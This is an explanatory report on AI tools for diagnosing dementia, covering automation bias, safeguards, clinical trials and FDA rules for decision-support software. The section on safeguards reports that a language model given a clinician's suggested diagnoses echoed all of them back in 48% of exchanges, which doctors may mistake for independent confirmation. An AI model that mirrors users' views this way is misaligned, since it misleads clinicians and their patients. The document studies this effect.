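PredictND is also an example of doctors trusting a tool too little. The tool gave 203 patients an extreme score, at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. For these patients, the tool alone was 96% accurate, compared with 90% for the clinicians alone and 93% for the clinicians with the tool. Bruun and colleagues conclude that the clinicians could have trusted the extreme scores more. But the published results don't show how often the clinicians changed a right forecast because of a wrong score, so nobody can calculate the clinicians' resistance from them.

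In two other dementia studies, the software measured the scan but didn't give a diagnosis. In *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia*, Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues (2021) had nine readers rate 45 MRI scans with and without a report that compared each patient's brain volumes with those of healthy people. With the report, sensitivity for abnormal shrinkage rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Specificity fell from 78.5% to 72.3%, but with so few readers and scans, the fall could be due to chance. The readers were more confident with the report, including in some of their wrong ratings.

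In *Prognostic value of Amyloid PET in Real-World Amnestic MCI* (Echeveste, Guillén and colleagues, 2026), two doctors read amyloid PET scans from 145 patients, first by eye and then with software that highlighted unusual areas. The different ways of reading gave conflicting results for 18 scans. The senior doctor, who had over 30 years of experience, was right about nine of these by eye but only two with the software. The other doctor was right about seven by eye and six with the software.

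This is weak evidence that the software misled the senior doctor. Echeveste and colleagues counted a positive reading as correct only if the patient later developed Alzheimer's dementia. The senior doctor mostly changed readings from negative to positive, and some of those patients may well have had amyloid without developing dementia during the study. The 18 scans were also unusually hard to read. Across the whole group, readings with the software were more strongly associated with later dementia than readings by eye.

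### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Whether an AI helps depends on how often it corrects the doctor and how often it misleads one. Suppose a doctor is right about 77% of patients alone, like the senior neurologist in *AD-CARE*'s reader study, and has an adoption and a resistance of 64% each, close to the rates for CORA. The doctor's accuracy with the AI is then:

accuracy with AI = D + (1 − D) × A × adoption − D × (1 − A) × (1 − resistance)

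D is the doctor's accuracy without the AI, and A is the AI's accuracy. The middle term is the share of patients for whom the AI corrects the doctor's mistake, and the last term is the share for whom the doctor abandons a correct diagnosis. If the AI is 85% accurate, the doctor's accuracy with the AI is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.85 × 0.64 − 0.77 × 0.15 × 0.36, or about 85%. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients at three levels of AI accuracy.

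| | AI 85% accurate | AI 65% accurate | AI 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 770 | 770 | 770 |
| Mistakes corrected | 125 | 96 | 88 |
| Right diagnoses abandoned | 42 | 97 | 111 |
| Right with AI | 853 | 769 | 747 |

If the AI's accuracy is below about 65%, the doctor would do better without it. A model whose accuracy falls from 85% on research data to 60% in an ordinary clinic therefore goes from improving doctors' judgement to worsening it, even if they treat its advice exactly as before.

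An AI can help a doctor who is more accurate than it is, because the doctor filters its advice. An AI that is right 70% of the time would raise this doctor's accuracy from 77% to about 79%. More accurate doctors need a more accurate AI, and a doctor who is right 90% of the time alone would benefit only if the AI were right more than about 84% of the time. Swedish doctors reached roughly 90% with the new blood tests, so an AI that helps a doctor today could make the same doctor less accurate once the clinic introduces such a test.

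The calculation assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right whether the doctor is right or wrong, but cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 cases that physicians first got wrong (80%) and in 473 of the 521 they first got right (91%). Given CORA's accuracy and the physicians' own rates, the calculation predicts an accuracy of about 84%, slightly above the actual 82.6%.

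The AI's and doctors' errors may overlap more in Alzheimer's disease, because many models are trained on doctors' diagnoses and reproduce their mistakes. If the 85% accurate AI were right in only half of the cases that the doctor gets wrong, the doctor's accuracy would rise to 83% instead of 85%. The break-even point would be about 68%.

The formula also treats adoption and resistance as fixed, although they depend on how the AI presents its advice. Suppose the AI supported every answer with citations that seemed to back it up, and adoption was 77% and resistance 35%. With the 85% accurate AI, the doctor would still be right about 845 of 1,000 patients, almost as many as before. But the doctor would abandon 75 correct diagnoses instead of 42, and the break-even point would be about 74%. Readers of a study that reported only average accuracy would hardly see the difference.

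### Which safeguards work?

A safeguard should raise resistance without lowering adoption much. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes might, for example, raise the doctor's resistance from 64% to 80% but lower adoption to 50%. With the 60% accurate AI, the doctor's accuracy would rise from about 75% to 78%. With the 85% accurate AI, it would fall slightly, from about 85% to 84%. A general warning therefore helps mainly when the AI is often wrong. With a more accurate AI, doctors need help recognising the particular cases in which it is likely to be wrong.

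The most popular proposal is for doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but the experiments are not encouraging. The proposal's support comes from Columbia DBMI's report that physicians give in more often when they see the AI's answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders in 70 clinicians. Bihorac reports average scores of 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Bihorac also describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an AI that gradually became less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall. The physicians who used CORA always answered first, and they still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

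Recording the doctor's diagnosis first is still worthwhile, because a hospital can't measure adoption or resistance without it. But the software should not pass that diagnosis to a language model that is about to give a second opinion. In Everett's trial, when the AI received a clinician's three suggested diagnoses before answering, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges that the researchers analysed, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor who gets their own ideas back may mistake them for independent confirmation.

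Better evidence supports showing doctors how uncertain the AI is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light that rated the recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The group that saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that didn't, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

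This is promising, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other language models to detect. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, because the case is misleading or its training data were wrong, other models may well make the same mistake and approve the answer. The trial should be repeated with natural errors. For dementia, it should include cases in which Alzheimer's disease is the obvious but wrong answer.

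Clinicians seem to respond to how certain a model is. In the PredictND study, their confidence rose by 7 points when the score was extreme but not when it was in the middle. The model's certainty is useful to them only if it is calibrated, because a confident wrong answer would otherwise reassure them.

Developers can go further and withhold uncertain answers, as GRAD does when it refers people for a PET scan. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding answers reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives. Clinicians may take the absence of an answer as reassurance. A memory clinic could reduce that risk by automatically arranging a next step, such as a scan or a specialist's review, whenever the AI gives no answer.

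Explanations and citations are also often meant as safeguards, but Jabbour's and Chanda's results suggest that they can't be the main ones. Chanda and colleagues propose that software should warn doctors when its search found only weak evidence, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before a doctor changes a diagnosis. Nobody has yet shown that these changes work.

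Training is probably necessary but not sufficient. Qazi's trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions, and nobody has compared them with untrained physicians in the same experiment. The evidence that clinical experience helps is somewhat better. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than less experienced ones, and *Stuck on Suggestions* also linked experience to less dependence on the AI.

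That experience may become rarer if doctors stop practising without the AI. AHRQ warns of deskilling, in which a doctor's ability to do a task alone declines through disuse. Bihorac describes a trial in which Chinese medical students attempted a difficult case a week after losing access to their AI tools. Of the students whose AI had only asked about their reasoning, 24.6% solved it, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask their AI for answers and 9% of those who had never had an AI. This result is preliminary because the researchers tested the students on only one case. If further trials confirm it, hospitals could train new doctors with an AI that asks which findings point away from Alzheimer's disease and shows its diagnosis only after they answer.

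## Does using the model improve diagnosis and care?

An accurate model may not help patients, even if doctors use it sensibly. The doctor may already have known the answer, or the answer may not change what the doctor does. It may also come too late, when the disease has passed the stage when drugs might work. Researchers therefore have to measure clinical utility, which is whether using a test or model leads to better decisions or better health, separately from accuracy.

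Suppose a model detects 85 of 100 patients with Alzheimer's disease, and doctors had already diagnosed 70 of the 85. Of the 15 new diagnoses, five come too late for treatment, and six are in patients who can't take the drugs or don't want them. The model has a sensitivity of 85% but changes treatment for only four patients. The other 11 may still benefit from an explanation and help with planning. Net benefit would not usually show how few patients' treatment changed, because researchers mostly compare a model with scanning everyone or no one, not with what doctors already do.

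### Four steps from the laboratory to a trial

Developers can evaluate a finished model in four steps, each closer to ordinary care:

- Silent running: the model receives the data of real patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see its answers. This shows whether the software copes with the clinic's data and how accurate it is there.
- Reader study: clinicians judge past cases with and without the model, as in the *AD-CARE* study. This can show whether the model changes their judgement, but no patient's care depends on it.
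- Small live study: a few clinicians use the model with current patients, mainly to find practical problems and risks.
- Randomised trial: chance decides which patients or clinics get the model. The groups should otherwise be similar, so a later difference in care probably comes from the model.

Trials often randomise whole clinics rather than individual patients. This is because a doctor who receives alerts about some patients may start to check the others more carefully too, which would hide the model's effect.

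Each of the last two steps has a reporting checklist. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small live studies. Researchers following it report who used the model, what training those users had, how the model fitted into their work, how often they followed or overrode its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the developers changed the software during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds AI items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers following it state which version of the model they tested, what data it needed, what staff did when the data were poor or missing, how its output contributed to decisions, and what kinds of errors it made.

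### Neurologists who never saw the model's answer

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sorts people into normal cognition, MCI and dementia, and gives a probability for each of ten causes, including Alzheimer's disease, Lewy body disease, vascular disease and psychiatric conditions. The study used data from 51,269 people in nine datasets. The model's AUC for the causes was 0.96 when the team pooled all the predictions and 0.91 when each cause counted equally. For pairs of causes in the same patient, the average AUC was 0.78.

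The paper became known for another result, reported in its abstract: the AUC of neurologists "augmented by our AI model" was 26.25% higher than that of neurologists alone. Twelve neurologists had given each of 100 cases a score from 0 to 100 for every possible diagnosis. The team then averaged each score with the model's probability and called the result the AI-assisted score. For example, if a neurologist gave Alzheimer's disease a score of 80 and the model gave it a probability of 20%, the AI-assisted score was 50.

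So no neurologist in the comparison saw the model's answer and then decided whether to change a diagnosis. A neurologist who had seen it might have stayed at 80 or dropped to 20, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often choose wrongly between the two.

Averaging can raise the AUC for purely statistical reasons. If two imperfect scores have different errors, some of those errors cancel out. Averaging also breaks ties. A neurologist may well give a rare condition such as prion disease a score of zero in nearly every case, and averaging in the model's probabilities then ranks those tied cases.

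The 26.25% is also a relative increase, equivalent to a rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.88, for example. The largest increase, 73%, was for prion disease. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the neurologists' unaided average for prion disease must have been below 0.58, which is close to guessing. Gains on such rare conditions raise the overall average. The team reported a 16.19% increase for seven radiologists, averaged the same way.

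The experiment is decent evidence that the model's output contained information the neurologists' scores lacked. It did not test whether neurologists diagnose better when they use the model, and Xue and colleagues call for prospective studies of patient care.

### PROMINENT

The European project PROMINENT is running a reader study in seven memory clinics. Its software combines a patient's test results and gives probabilities for the diagnosis and the underlying disease. The software runs on cNeuro, the commercial successor to PredictND, and cNeuro's manufacturer is a partner in the project.

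*Evaluation and Validation of a Precision Medicine Platform in Neurodegenerative Disease (PROMINENT)* (Sannemann, Rhodius-Meester et al., 2025) describes two planned studies. In the first, two clinicians at each clinic will review the records of 50 past patients, 350 in all, working step by step as they would in practice. The study will compare assessments of each case with and without the software. The main outcomes are the diagnostic resources clinicians need to reach a final diagnosis and how confident they are in it. The second study will ask clinicians, patients and care partners whether the software and its reports are useful.

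The paper contains no results. Alzheimer Europe's *PROMINENT project updates on recent progress* (2025) reports that enrolment began in June 2025. The European Union's research database, CORDIS, describes both studies as prospective (*Precision Medicine Platform in Neurodegenerative Disease*), but the software comparison uses past cases.

Resource use is a sensible outcome to measure, because patients benefit if clinicians can reach the same diagnosis with fewer spinal taps. But clinicians reviewing old records don't face a worried patient or a six-month wait for a scan, so real savings could be smaller or larger. Confidence is a weaker outcome. In the PredictND study of forecasts, clinicians became more confident while their accuracy barely changed, so a rise in clinicians' confidence during PROMINENT would mean little unless accuracy rose too.

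### Live use in memory clinics

An earlier version of the same software has already been tested in a small live study. Van Gils, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues (2024, *Use of a digital tool to support the diagnostic process*) gave it to 14 clinicians at five Dutch memory clinics, who saw 43 new patients. The researchers uploaded the test results and had someone in each clinic to help.

Even so, the clinicians used the software for only 34 of the patients, and most ignored large parts of it. Automatic brain measurements were available for 27 patients, but only four clinicians used them, for a total of ten patients. One clinic's standard MRI scans lacked the images the software needed. The clinicians' average confidence was 80 out of 100 with the software and 74 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

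The interviews explain some of this. One clinician, who had reached the same diagnosis without the software, said "it is merely doing the same thing as I do". The software was built to find which disease was the cause, but clinicians with very old patients often cared more about what help the patient needed at home. Others distrusted its results because their patients' data were incomplete.

Clinicians' favorite part was a printed report that explains the diagnosis to the patient in plain language. The clinicians entered the diagnosis themselves. Only 23 of the 43 patients returned a follow-up questionnaire after six months, and 78% of those who did wanted their doctor to use the report again. The most useful part of an AI product may therefore have little to do with how accurate the product is.

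LUMEN, a British project that also aims at something other than the diagnosis itself, uses a language model to guide caregivers through describing changes in the patient before the clinic visit. Memory clinics need an account of symptoms from someone who knows the patient well. According to the Health Research Authority's *LUMEN Clinical Feasibility and Qualitative Assessment*, the first information-gathering appointment, led by a nurse, takes about two hours and is emotionally taxing for patients and carers.

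FindATrial's *LUMEN* lists LUMEN as an observational feasibility study, though people often call it a trial. The study has an estimated 60 participants at one site, in North Shields, and was recruiting in April 2026, according to Decentrialz's *Large Language Model for Understanding and Monitoring Elderly Neurocognition*. A study like this can show whether caregivers manage the conversation and whether clinicians find the result useful. To show that LUMEN improves diagnosis, researchers would need to compare it with ordinary interviews and check for symptoms that the software left out or made up. An American pilot, *A Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, is closer to such a comparison because each of its 25 participants had one interview with an AI agent that covers about 70 symptoms and a separate one with a clinician.

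### A randomised trial in nine clinics

The most informative evidence comes from primary care. In *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025) randomised nine clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis to test an AI tool that searches a patient's existing health record for signs of dementia. Three clinics carried on as usual. In three others, doctors received a message when the AI flagged a patient. The last three used the AI and also invited patients to fill in a ten-question online survey about their memory and daily life. The 5,325 patients had no recorded dementia or MCI at the start.

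| | Usual care | AI alone | AI and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis within a year | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Tests or scans that can form part of a dementia assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Odds of a diagnosis compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |

The combination led to about three more diagnoses per 100 patients than usual care, and diagnoses came earlier. The AI alone did not increase diagnoses, and it probably didn't reduce them either. The apparent decrease could be due to chance, and an analysis of time to diagnosis slightly favored the AI.

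Yet the AI was identifying people at higher risk. In all three groups, the patients it flagged were more likely to receive a diagnosis within the year. This includes the usual-care clinics, where doctors never saw the AI's results and were finding many of these patients without its help.

The number of alerts may have been another problem. In the combined group, 1,825 patients did not complete the questionnaire, and the AI flagged 663 of them (36%). Doctors diagnosed dementia or MCI in 24% of those flagged and 11% of the rest. Doctors could easily learn to ignore alerts that flag more than a third of these patients and lead to no diagnosis about three times out of four. The main paper doesn't report how often doctors opened the messages or acted on them, which would help explain why the AI alone failed.

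It is also unclear why the combination worked. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients (21%) completed the questionnaire, yet the clinics made about 70 more diagnoses than they would have at the usual-care rate. If the questionnaire alone were responsible, about 15 of every 100 people who completed it would have received an extra diagnosis, which seems high. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the AI more. But the study had no questionnaire-only group, so the AI may have contributed nothing. The clinics may also have differed from the start. The analysis found almost no variation between them, but nine clinics are too few to measure this reliably.

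Indiana University School of Medicine's press release, *Zero-cost, AI-driven digital detection identifies Alzheimer's and related dementias* (2025), leaves out the clinics that had only the AI. It also reports that the combined method increased the rate of new diagnoses by 31%, but that figure is the increase in the odds. The share of patients with a new diagnosis rose from 12.4% to 15.4%, an increase of about 25%. The claim that the method needs no clinician time is true only of the screening, because the extra assessments take time.

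The trial's biggest limitation is its main outcome, a new code for dementia or MCI in the patient's record. The researchers did not check whether the diagnoses were right, so a wrong diagnosis that followed a false alarm counted as a success. They also did not measure whether patients had a better quality of life or stayed independent for longer.

Trials of screening without AI have also had mixed results. Boustani and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Indiana in which research assistants gave older patients a short memory test. Doctors then diagnosed dementia in 3.4% of these patients, compared with 3.1% of those who weren't tested. In a Bronx trial of patients who already had cognitive complaints, a short test more than tripled the odds of some improvement in their care, such as a diagnosis, a scan or a referral. The trials measured different outcomes, but it makes sense that a test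 would change care more when someone is already worried.

More evidence should follow. The trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, also includes clinics in south Florida, which the 2025 paper does not cover. *Exposure to clinical decision support and training increases primary care clinician* (2025) reports on clinicians' confidence in a randomised trial of decision-support software for cognitive impairment in 38 primary care clinics, but not on the trial's main outcomes.

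### What clinicians ask for

More clinicians say they would use such software than actually use it. *Assessing the Views of Professionals, Patients, and Care Partners* (van Gils, Visser and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 109 clinicians from European memory clinics in 2020. About 81% said they would probably or certainly use a diagnostic tool, and 76% a prognostic one. These figures may be too high, because people who dislike computer tools are less likely to answer an online survey about them. In a later European survey of 84 clinicians, *Deciphering Perspectives* (2025), more than half had no knowledge or experience of such tools.

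Both surveys found that clinicians want accuracy and ease of use. In the 2020 survey, they worried most about software that doesn't connect to the patient's electronic record and leaves no room for their own observations. One geriatrician feared getting a useless answer, "such as 64% chance of Alzheimer's disease". A well-calibrated 64% could help a clinician decide whether to order a scan, but not if the patient would get the scan anyway.

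In the 2025 survey, most respondents thought it vital for a tool to assess eligibility for the new drugs, but they were lukewarm about one that predicts amyloid. This seems contradictory, since patients must have amyloid to receive the drugs. Perhaps respondents reasoned that patients need a confirming test before treatment whatever the model predicts.

The 2020 project also asked a panel at a Dutch conference what would convince them that a tool is valid and usable. A randomised trial scored 4.0 out of 5, while clear information about the tool and scientific papers on its models each scored 4.3. For the main outcome of such a trial, 38% chose something that matters to patients, such as quality of life, and 31% chose diagnostic accuracy.

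### How accurate must a blood test be?

Professional bodies have set few numerical standards for AI in dementia, but the Alzheimer's Association has set some for blood tests. *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) has two:

- For triage, meaning that a positive result leads to a PET scan or spinal fluid test, a blood test needs at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity.
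- To replace PET or spinal fluid testing, it needs at least 90% for both.

The standards apply only to people with measurable cognitive impairment who see a specialist in memory disorders, and only as part of a full examination. The panel warns that many tests on the market do not meet the standards, especially when used with a single cutoff. It set the thresholds before it reviewed the evidence, which consisted of 49 observational studies of 31 tests (Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical practice guideline for blood-based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup*). Both recommendations are conditional and rest on low-certainty evidence, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Clinical Practice Guideline* summary. The Association plans to update the guideline as new evidence appears, but a 2026 review, *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience*, still gives the same figures.

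The summary also says that a negative triage result rules out Alzheimer's pathology, which is too strong for clinics where many patients have amyloid. If 600 of 1,000 patients have it, a test that just meets the triage standard misses 60 of them and correctly clears 300 of the other 400, so one in six negative results is wrong.

In a general practice where 200 of 1,000 patients have amyloid, the same test gives 180 true positives and 200 false positives. *Cutting through the noise* reports that another expert group, the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, asks for more than 85% specificity for triage in primary care. At 85% specificity, the test would give 120 false positives.

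The Alzheimer's Association's *Decision Support Tool for the Use of BBMs for Alzheimer's Disease Pathology* (2026) gives primary care doctors a flowchart instead of thresholds. Before ordering a test, the doctor considers whether knowing about the pathology would affect any decision. If it would not, care continues without the test. Doctors could usefully ask the same question before running an AI model.

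### Should a randomised trial come first?

Some people want a randomised trial before clinics rely on a model. Others think strong evidence of accuracy is enough if hospitals monitor the model once it is in use.

The Indianapolis trial is a good example of why trials are needed. In earlier validation, the AI had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%, so many people would have expected it to lead to more diagnoses. Monitoring would have made it look successful, because flagged patients often went on to receive a diagnosis. Only the comparison with usual care showed that the AI alone had made no measurable difference. A model can also mislead doctors, and a wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease is hard to take back. Once every clinic has the model, there is no usual-care group left for comparison.

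One argument against waiting for trials is that medicine accepts other tests based on accuracy studies, as the Alzheimer's Association did when it endorsed blood tests. If a cheaper test finds the same patients as a PET scan, and doctors already know what to do with the scan's result, a trial would mostly confirm what they know. Trials are also slow. The protocol for the Indianapolis trial appeared in 2022 and the results in November 2025, and a language model may be obsolete in less time than that. Meanwhile, according to Boustani and colleagues, more than half of older adults in primary care never receive a formal and timely diagnosis.

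A trial that measures patients' health would also have to be very large. Suppose a model changes the treatment of one patient in ten, and the new treatment lowers those patients' risk of losing their independence within two years from 40% to 30%. Across all patients, the risk falls only from 40% to 39%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need more than 37,000 patients in each group.

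This is a strong objection to demanding proof of better health, but a weaker one to trials in general. A trial that checked patients' diagnoses against amyloid scans could detect an increase in correct diagnoses from 80% to 90% with about 200 patients in each group, or more if it randomised whole clinics. Practical Neurology's *Blood-Based Biomarker Testing Improves Neurologists' Diagnostic Concordance for Early Alzheimer's* describes a randomised study of a blood test in which 142 neurologists completed 852 virtual patient encounters. The test made their diagnoses more consistent and reduced their use of PET and spinal fluid tests. The study shows that researchers can run a randomised trial of a diagnostic tool without waiting years for patients to decline, although virtual patients can't show what happens in a real clinic.

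Whether a model needs a trial depends on how it is supposed to help. Accuracy evidence can be enough for a model that replaces an existing test, if it is as accurate as that test in the same kind of patient and doctors use its result in the same way. A model that sends alerts or suggests diagnoses can help only by changing what doctors do, which accuracy studies don't measure, so it should have a trial first. The trial need not delay adoption much, because a hospital group that plans to introduce a model everywhere can choose at random which clinics get it first and use the others for comparison until they get it too.

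## What evidence does the law require?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally let companies sell diagnostic software without a randomised trial. The evidence they require depends on the product's intended use and how much harm a wrong result could do in that use. Two companies selling the same algorithm could face very different reviews if they describe its intended use differently.

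The binding laws are also much vaguer than the guidance. A statute may require "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, and the regulator then describes in guidance the studies it would like to see. Companies can satisfy the law in other ways, but reviewers will probably ask why they did. Most of the specific requests for tests at new hospitals or separate results for each patient group are in guidance, and the most important US document on AI devices is still a draft.

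### Three products

A memory clinic might use any of these three products. The first measures the patient's hippocampus on an MRI scan and compares the measurement with those of healthy people of the same age. The second combines the scan with cognitive scores to estimate the patient's chance of developing dementia within three years. The third is a general chatbot that a doctor asks for a diagnosis after pasting in the patient's notes.

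| | Brain-volume software | Dementia forecast | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Measure brain regions | Estimate a patient's risk | Answer questions on any subject |
| United States | Device, usually class II | Device if it analyses a scan, probably class II | Normally not a device |
| European Union | Usually class IIa | Class IIa or higher | Normally not a device |
| Great Britain | Class I or IIa | Class I or IIa | Normally not a device |

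The chatbot may influence the diagnosis more than the other two, yet it faces the fewest medical rules because its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis. A disclaimer doesn't always exempt a product from those rules, because regulators also look at advertising. If a company sells "measurement" software but promises early detection of Alzheimer's disease on its website, that promise is evidence of a different intended use.

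### Three routes to the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into classes I to III by risk. Diagnostic software normally reaches the market by one of three routes, all set out in binding law.

The 510(k) route is for a device that resembles one already on the market, called the predicate. The company must show "substantial equivalence," which means the new device has the same intended use, is at least as safe and effective, and has no technological differences that raise new kinds of safety questions. For brain-volume software, the evidence mainly covers measurement, such as how closely the volumes match an expert's tracing and how much they vary between two scans of the same person. The company doesn't have to show that the volumes help doctors diagnose better. If the first product of a type was cleared without that evidence, later ones won't need it either.

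De Novo is the route for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The company must show that general rules, such as those on quality control and incident reports, and any special controls together give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Special controls are requirements that FDA writes for one type of device, and every later product of that type must meet them. The forecasting software BrainSee went through De Novo, and FDA wrote special controls for its device type. A competitor can then use 510(k), with BrainSee as the predicate.

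Premarket approval is for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The company has to prove that its device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate, and this usually requires clinical studies. Software that replaced the doctor in deciding who should receive anti-amyloid infusions might well fall into this class.

An industry guide, *FDA guidance on AI in medical devices*, estimates that 96% to 97% of AI devices went through the 510(k) route, 2% to 3% through De Novo and under 1% through premarket approval. It describes the clinical evidence for 510(k) as often limited. None of the three routes has a general minimum for sensitivity or AUC. A device's manufacturer proposes a target, and FDA decides whether it is good enough for the intended use.

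### The exemption for decision-support software

Some software avoids all three routes. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but not binding. Software must meet all four of the statute's criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
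2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion rules out almost every model that analyzes brain scans. The guidance, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), counts even enhancing an image or measuring something in it as analysis. Brain-volume software is therefore a device, even though it offers no diagnosis. Software that uses a radiologist's written remark about a shrunken hippocampus can still qualify, because the remark is medical information.

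FDA points out that it had regulated image software as a device for many years before the exemption. The distinction also has a practical basis, since a doctor can check whether a written finding supports a diagnosis but not whether a network has interpreted thousands of pixels correctly. However, the type of data doesn't reliably show how often a model is wrong. CARE-AD used only clinical notes, so it would have met the first criterion, but its ten-year forecasts were no better than guessing.

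Software that relies on blood tests is harder to classify. Software that turns a laboratory instrument's raw signal into a result is a device, but software that uses the finished result may not be. FDA generally accepts the result as medical information if the software uses it consistently with the test's required labelling. The Amsterdam model uses such results and needs no image. But a label that covers detecting amyloid doesn't necessarily cover forecasting dementia, and FDA is also wary of inputs without established relevance to the recommendation. A company that sold the model without review would take a legal risk on both points.

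Software for patients or caregivers doesn't qualify. If the Amsterdam team's calculator were a commercial product for families, the third criterion would make it a device regardless of its inputs.

### When the software gives only one answer

FDA has long interpreted the third criterion to mean that exempt software offers options and doesn't direct the doctor. Software could qualify if it gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, but not if it gave a single diagnosis. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the January 2026 revision of FDA's guidance, which replaced the 2022 version.

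Under the revised guidance, software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion. However, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could change its policy without asking Congress.

In one example, software may draft a single treatment plan for patients with diagnosed cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences, for a clinician to review and finalise. FDA will enforce the rules if the software also analyses PET scans. Another example is software that gives a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable".

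The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap for Alzheimer's disease. In the Brazilian autopsy study, almost half of the people with Alzheimer's disease also had a second disease, so alternative or additional diagnoses are seldom highly improbable. If the software's own estimates are used to judge whether alternatives are improbable, a badly calibrated model will qualify for lenient regulatory treatment in the cases where it is overconfident.

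FDA discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. It covers errors of both commission and omission, and it considers how automated the software is and how quickly the doctor must decide. Software for urgent decisions fails, because the doctor wouldn't have time to check it. (An earlier version, from 6 January, also mentioned time pressure in places under the third criterion. FDA deleted a leftover reference on 29 January.)

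Dementia diagnosis is rarely urgent, so memory-clinic software should pass this part easily. But time alone doesn't prevent automation bias. The physicians in Qazi's trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed planted errors.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language:

- who should use the software and for which patients
- what data it needs, and which of a patient's data are missing
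- how the developers built and validated it, with results from clinical studies
- for which groups its performance is untested or highly variable.

In one of FDA's examples, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, but doesn't tell doctors whether the development and validation data were independent or which variables influenced a recommendation. The software is therefore a device. If the developer had disclosed enough, the software might have been exempt, in which case FDA would not have reviewed the validation before sale. The exemption relies on doctors to notice data leakage or an unrepresentative test group, problems that many journal reviewers have missed.

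### FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

For AI that is a device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* gives the fullest account of the evidence. FDA published it in January 2025 as a draft labelled "Draft – Not for Implementation". In October 2026, FDA listed it among its priorities to finalise in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Companies can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers will ask, but it is not binding.

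For external validation, the draft says that test data should generally come from sites that did not supply development data, and that the company should explain how it kept the test data away from the developers. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and mentions mixing large academic hospitals with community ones. For dementia, the mix of hospitals matters more than geography, because patients at university memory clinics in Boston, Chicago and San Francisco may resemble one another more than they resemble those at an ordinary clinic ten miles away.

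A company that relies on foreign data should explain how the patients, disease prevalence and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The only real test of the Cambridge model's forecasts was in Singapore, so its developers should make this comparison if they rely on that test.

FDA also wants to know how the company established the reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. If clinicians supplied the diagnoses, the company should report their qualifications, what data they saw and how often they disagreed. The people who make the reference diagnosis should not see the device's output. A company could still use clinical diagnosis as the standard instead of amyloid PET or autopsy, but it would have to justify the choice.

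Calibration gets much less attention. A device that makes forecasts may need "survival analysis, calibration analysis, and/or discrimination analysis", along with data that follow patients over time. Because of the words "may" and "and/or", a company could report a C-index without reporting whether the device's predicted probabilities are accurate.

FDA recommends analyzing results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, and, if relevant, the user's skill. The study needs enough patients to support a formal statistical conclusion about a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A company might consider ten affected patients reasonable, but that is far too few to show that the model works in that subgroup.

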